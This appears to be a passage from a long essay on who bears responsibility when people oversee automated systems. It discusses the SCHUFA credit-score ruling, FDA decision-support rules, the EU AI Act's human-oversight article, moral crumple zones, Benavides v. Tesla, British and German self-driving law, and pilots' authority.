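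A company that sells algorithmic advice can argue that the article doesn't apply to it, because its customers make the decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued this after a lender received negative information from it and refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

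In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself making a decision when it produced a person's credit score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low, so the score played "a determining role". The judges also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't have the information.

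A legal analysis in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depends on this finding about how banks behave. Suppose one bank rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another also looks at their income and savings and rejects 60. The same score probably counts as a decision at the first bank but might not at the second. An agency's legal duties therefore depend on how its customers use the score, and the judgment sets no percentage at which advice becomes a decision.

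Even so, the ruling sensibly holds SCHUFA responsible, since only SCHUFA could find and correct an error in its calculation. A bank could also prevent a wrong refusal by considering more than the score, and the judges did not decide whether the bank's refusal might be an automated decision too.

The EDPS similarly recommends that, wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation using the system should presume that it is making the decisions and oversee it accordingly. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to score suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the score. This presumption would partly answer Green's objection that a nominal human check can shield a faulty algorithm.

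### Medical advice that a doctor can check

In American law, the regulation of medical software depends more on whether a health professional can check its advice than on who makes the final decision. In 2016 Congress excluded some software from the definition of a medical device. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), excluded software must not analyse medical images, and it must support a health professional who can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. A program that warns of a known drug interaction and gives its reasons can therefore avoid regulation as a device, but one that marks suspicious areas on a scan can't, even if a radiologist makes every diagnosis.

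The FDA used to treat software for urgent decisions as a device almost automatically. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance drops most of the language to that effect, but the agency now considers time pressure and the level of automation when judging whether a professional can review the advice. This is a reasonable change, because a doctor with an hour can check an explanation that would be useless in a cardiac arrest. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA has also become more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. A list is level 3 on Sheridan's scale and a single recommendation is level 4, and at both levels the doctor still has to act.

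LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, works without a specialist's review. It analyses photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and indicates whether a clinic should refer the patient to an eye doctor. The FDA authorised it in 2018 after a clinical trial. The clinic's staff usually aren't qualified to check its reading, so they could not prevent a wrong result by being more careful. Responsibility for such errors belongs with the maker, which has said it accepts liability for the system's performance.

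The American test for advisory software is weak because people who are able to check advice may not check it well. In the life-support experiment, most of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to reject it. The FDA's classification mainly determines what a company must prove before selling the software. It doesn't settle who pays for a mistake, and a patient can still sue a doctor who carelessly followed bad advice.

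### What the EU will require of human overseers

The EU's AI Act goes further than a right to human involvement and specifies what the human must be able to do. Its *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, reject that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

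Awareness of automation bias may achieve little by itself, since explaining it to Skitka's students only partly reduced their errors. The AI Act adds a stronger safeguard for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, by requiring two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing and border control. A second crew member made no difference in Skitka's experiment, but those pairs worked together. Separate checks should help more if the second person doesn't know what the first concluded.

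Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

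The article will also have little direct effect on vehicles. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, most of the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to products covered by a separate list of EU safety laws, including those for cars and aircraft. EU bodies must instead take the requirements into account when they write new rules for those products.

Where it does apply, Article 14 puts the main burden on the company that designs the system, while another article requires the organisation using it to appoint overseers with enough competence, training and authority. The company can improve the display and the organisation can reduce the workload, which can prevent errors that an individual overseer can't. But a company could provide every function Article 14 lists without showing that overseers catch mistakes.

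The law professor Talia Gillis writes in *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (European Corporate Governance Institute, 2022) that lawmakers often require a person to make the final decision but require tests of the algorithm alone. In a mathematical model by Gillis and two colleagues, hiding a characteristic such as race from an algorithm could increase unequal treatment if the person using it was biased. Testing only the algorithm would miss this effect, so Gillis wants regulators to assess the person and the algorithm together.

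### The person nearest the accident

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident that they had little control over. This protects the system's reputation and, with it, the companies that built and ran the system.

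Elish's examples include Air France 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but it meant only that the control system had stopped signaling the valve to stay open. The operators then cut back the emergency cooling water, which made the accident worse. Their mistake was serious, but a better indicator could have prevented it.

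Some supervisors, however, accept a duty and then ignore it. The clearest case is the operator in the Tempe crash, whose whole job was to watch the road but who streamed a television show. Having little to do for most of the trip did not force the operator to do that.

It is fair to hold people to a duty only if they can keep it. Anyone can put a phone away, but nobody can stay equally alert through weeks of uneventful driving, even if they sincerely promise to. A fair test is to ask what a conscientious operator would probably have done after the same training and the same hours in the seat. If most would have prevented the accident, it is reasonable to blame one who didn't. If many would have missed the hazard too, more of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job.

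The Tempe operator fails this test, but Elish's argument still applies to what happened afterwards. Uber had removed other protections, yet prosecutors charged only the operator. The operator's fault doesn't cancel Uber's, and a criminal case against one person is a poor way to deal with both.

### Benavides v. Tesla

An American civil jury can divide fault by percentage, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people standing nearby, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

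Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* notes that Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the parked car. But McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed.

Tesla blamed the driver, telling Fortune (2025) that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology". This kind of defence had worked before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking. The jury cleared Tesla. But Benavides and Angulo had not agreed to supervise Autopilot, and Judge Beth Bloom allowed their most important claims to go to trial.

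The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that the car should have had three more features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written in support of Tesla, lists these as:

- a geofence, which would have blocked Autopilot in the area of the crash
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

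McGee's foot on the accelerator weakens the claim about braking, since a driver who presses the pedal normally expects the car to speed up. It matters less to the claim about the geofence, because without Autopilot on that road McGee would have had to steer and might not have risked bending down. A camera could have detected that he was looking away, but the warning might have come too late to help.

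In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to the financial site Fintool. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. If the first two sums are a 33% share, the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million.

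Insurance Journal reports that Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce case page (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

The Chamber argues that the plaintiffs identified no 2019 car that would have prevented the crash, and that ordinary buyers did not expect the missing features. It adds that braking for hazards outside the lane would have caused more false alarms, and that large verdicts discourage companies from offering new safety technology. The point about false alarms is sound. But Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, already worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to watch the driver, so two of the three features were possible in 2019, even if unusual.

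Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This confuses Tesla's share of the blame with how badly it behaved, since a company can cause a third of a loss and still deserve punishment for its conduct. It is harder to say whether Tesla deserved punishment under Florida law, because the Chamber maintains that the car met all the industry standards of the time. The size of the punitive award is also open to dispute, since it is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation but only about 1.5 times the whole loss.

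The division of fault is reasonable. McGee could have prevented this crash by stopping before he looked for the phone. Tesla could have made many such crashes less likely, and NHTSA later concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak. But 33% is one jury's judgement of one crash and would be a poor guide to a case where the driver was watching the road.

### When the law lets a driver look away

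McGee had a driver's full duty throughout, as anyone using partial automation does. That duty makes sense while only the driver can catch the car's mistakes. If the car is allowed to drive without anyone watching, the law needs a different rule, and Great Britain and Germany have chosen different ones.

| | Great Britain, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Germany, under its Road Traffic Act |
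|---|---|---|
| While the car drives itself | The person is a "user-in-charge", with immunity from prosecution for how the car drives | The person is still legally the driver but may look away |
| After a takeover request | The immunity ends once the time allowed for taking over has passed | The driver must take over without delay |
| If the car injures someone | The insurer pays, and can then claim from whoever was at fault | The vehicle's keeper is liable without proof of fault, and insurance pays |

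The British immunity covers offences such as speeding or running a red light. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive, and remains responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. Responsibility for the driving passes to the company that obtained the car's authorisation, which must ensure that the car keeps driving safely and legally. Regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds safety information from them. In 2025 the government said the full scheme would start in the second half of 2027.

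This puts responsibility on the company, which can correct a fault in every car at once, rather than on a passenger reading a book, who could not have corrected it. Responsibility is harder to assign during the handover to the driver. UN Regulation 157 gives a driver at least ten seconds to take over in normal operation, but response times vary widely, and someone who responds in good faith but slowly could lose the immunity while still working out what is happening. A court should then ask whether a careful person could have done better in the time available.

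German drivers have a heavier duty. Besides responding to requests to take over, they must take over if obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer work as intended. A burst tyre would presumably qualify, but it is less clear what should be obvious to a driver who is legally watching a film. The car must record when control passes between the person and the system, so a court can at least establish which of them was driving.

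German law also separates paying for an injury from deserving blame. The keeper is liable even if they were at home when the car crashed and could not have prevented it. This is useful because an injured pedestrian can claim from the keeper's insurance without first proving what went wrong in the software. The insurer can then pursue the manufacturer, which is much better placed to fix the fault. When a Level 4 car has a technical supervisor, the keeper must also insure against that person's mistakes.

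### The captain's final authority

International aviation rules give the pilot in command final authority over an aircraft, and American regulations make that pilot "directly responsible" for its operation. In an emergency, the pilot may refuse a controller's instruction and break other rules as far as necessary. Switching on the autopilot does not transfer any of this responsibility to the manufacturer, whereas engaging a self-driving system in a car in Britain will transfer some of the driver's.

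Holding the supervisor responsible is fairer to captains than it would be to drivers, who lack a captain's training and have no qualified colleague beside them. The two pilots at San Francisco had a working speed display and full control of the engines, so it is reasonable to hold them responsible for failing to watch their speed, and to hold the companies responsible for explaining the autothrottle badly.

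But authority is of little use without the information needed to exercise it. The captain of Lion Air Flight 610 had final authority over the aircraft, but Boeing had left one of its systems out of the manual. Boeing could have prevented both that crash and the second MAX crash, in Ethiopia, before either crew boarded. In a 2021 agreement with the families of victims of the Ethiopian crash, the company accepted liability and agreed not to blame the pilots.

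The two pilots who left Garmin's Autoland on over Colorado were still in command, and would have had to answer for that choice if the landing had gone wrong. A passenger who presses the Autoland button because the only pilot has collapsed can't judge the approach or take over, so responsibility for a bad landing would lie with the people who designed, approved and maintained the system.
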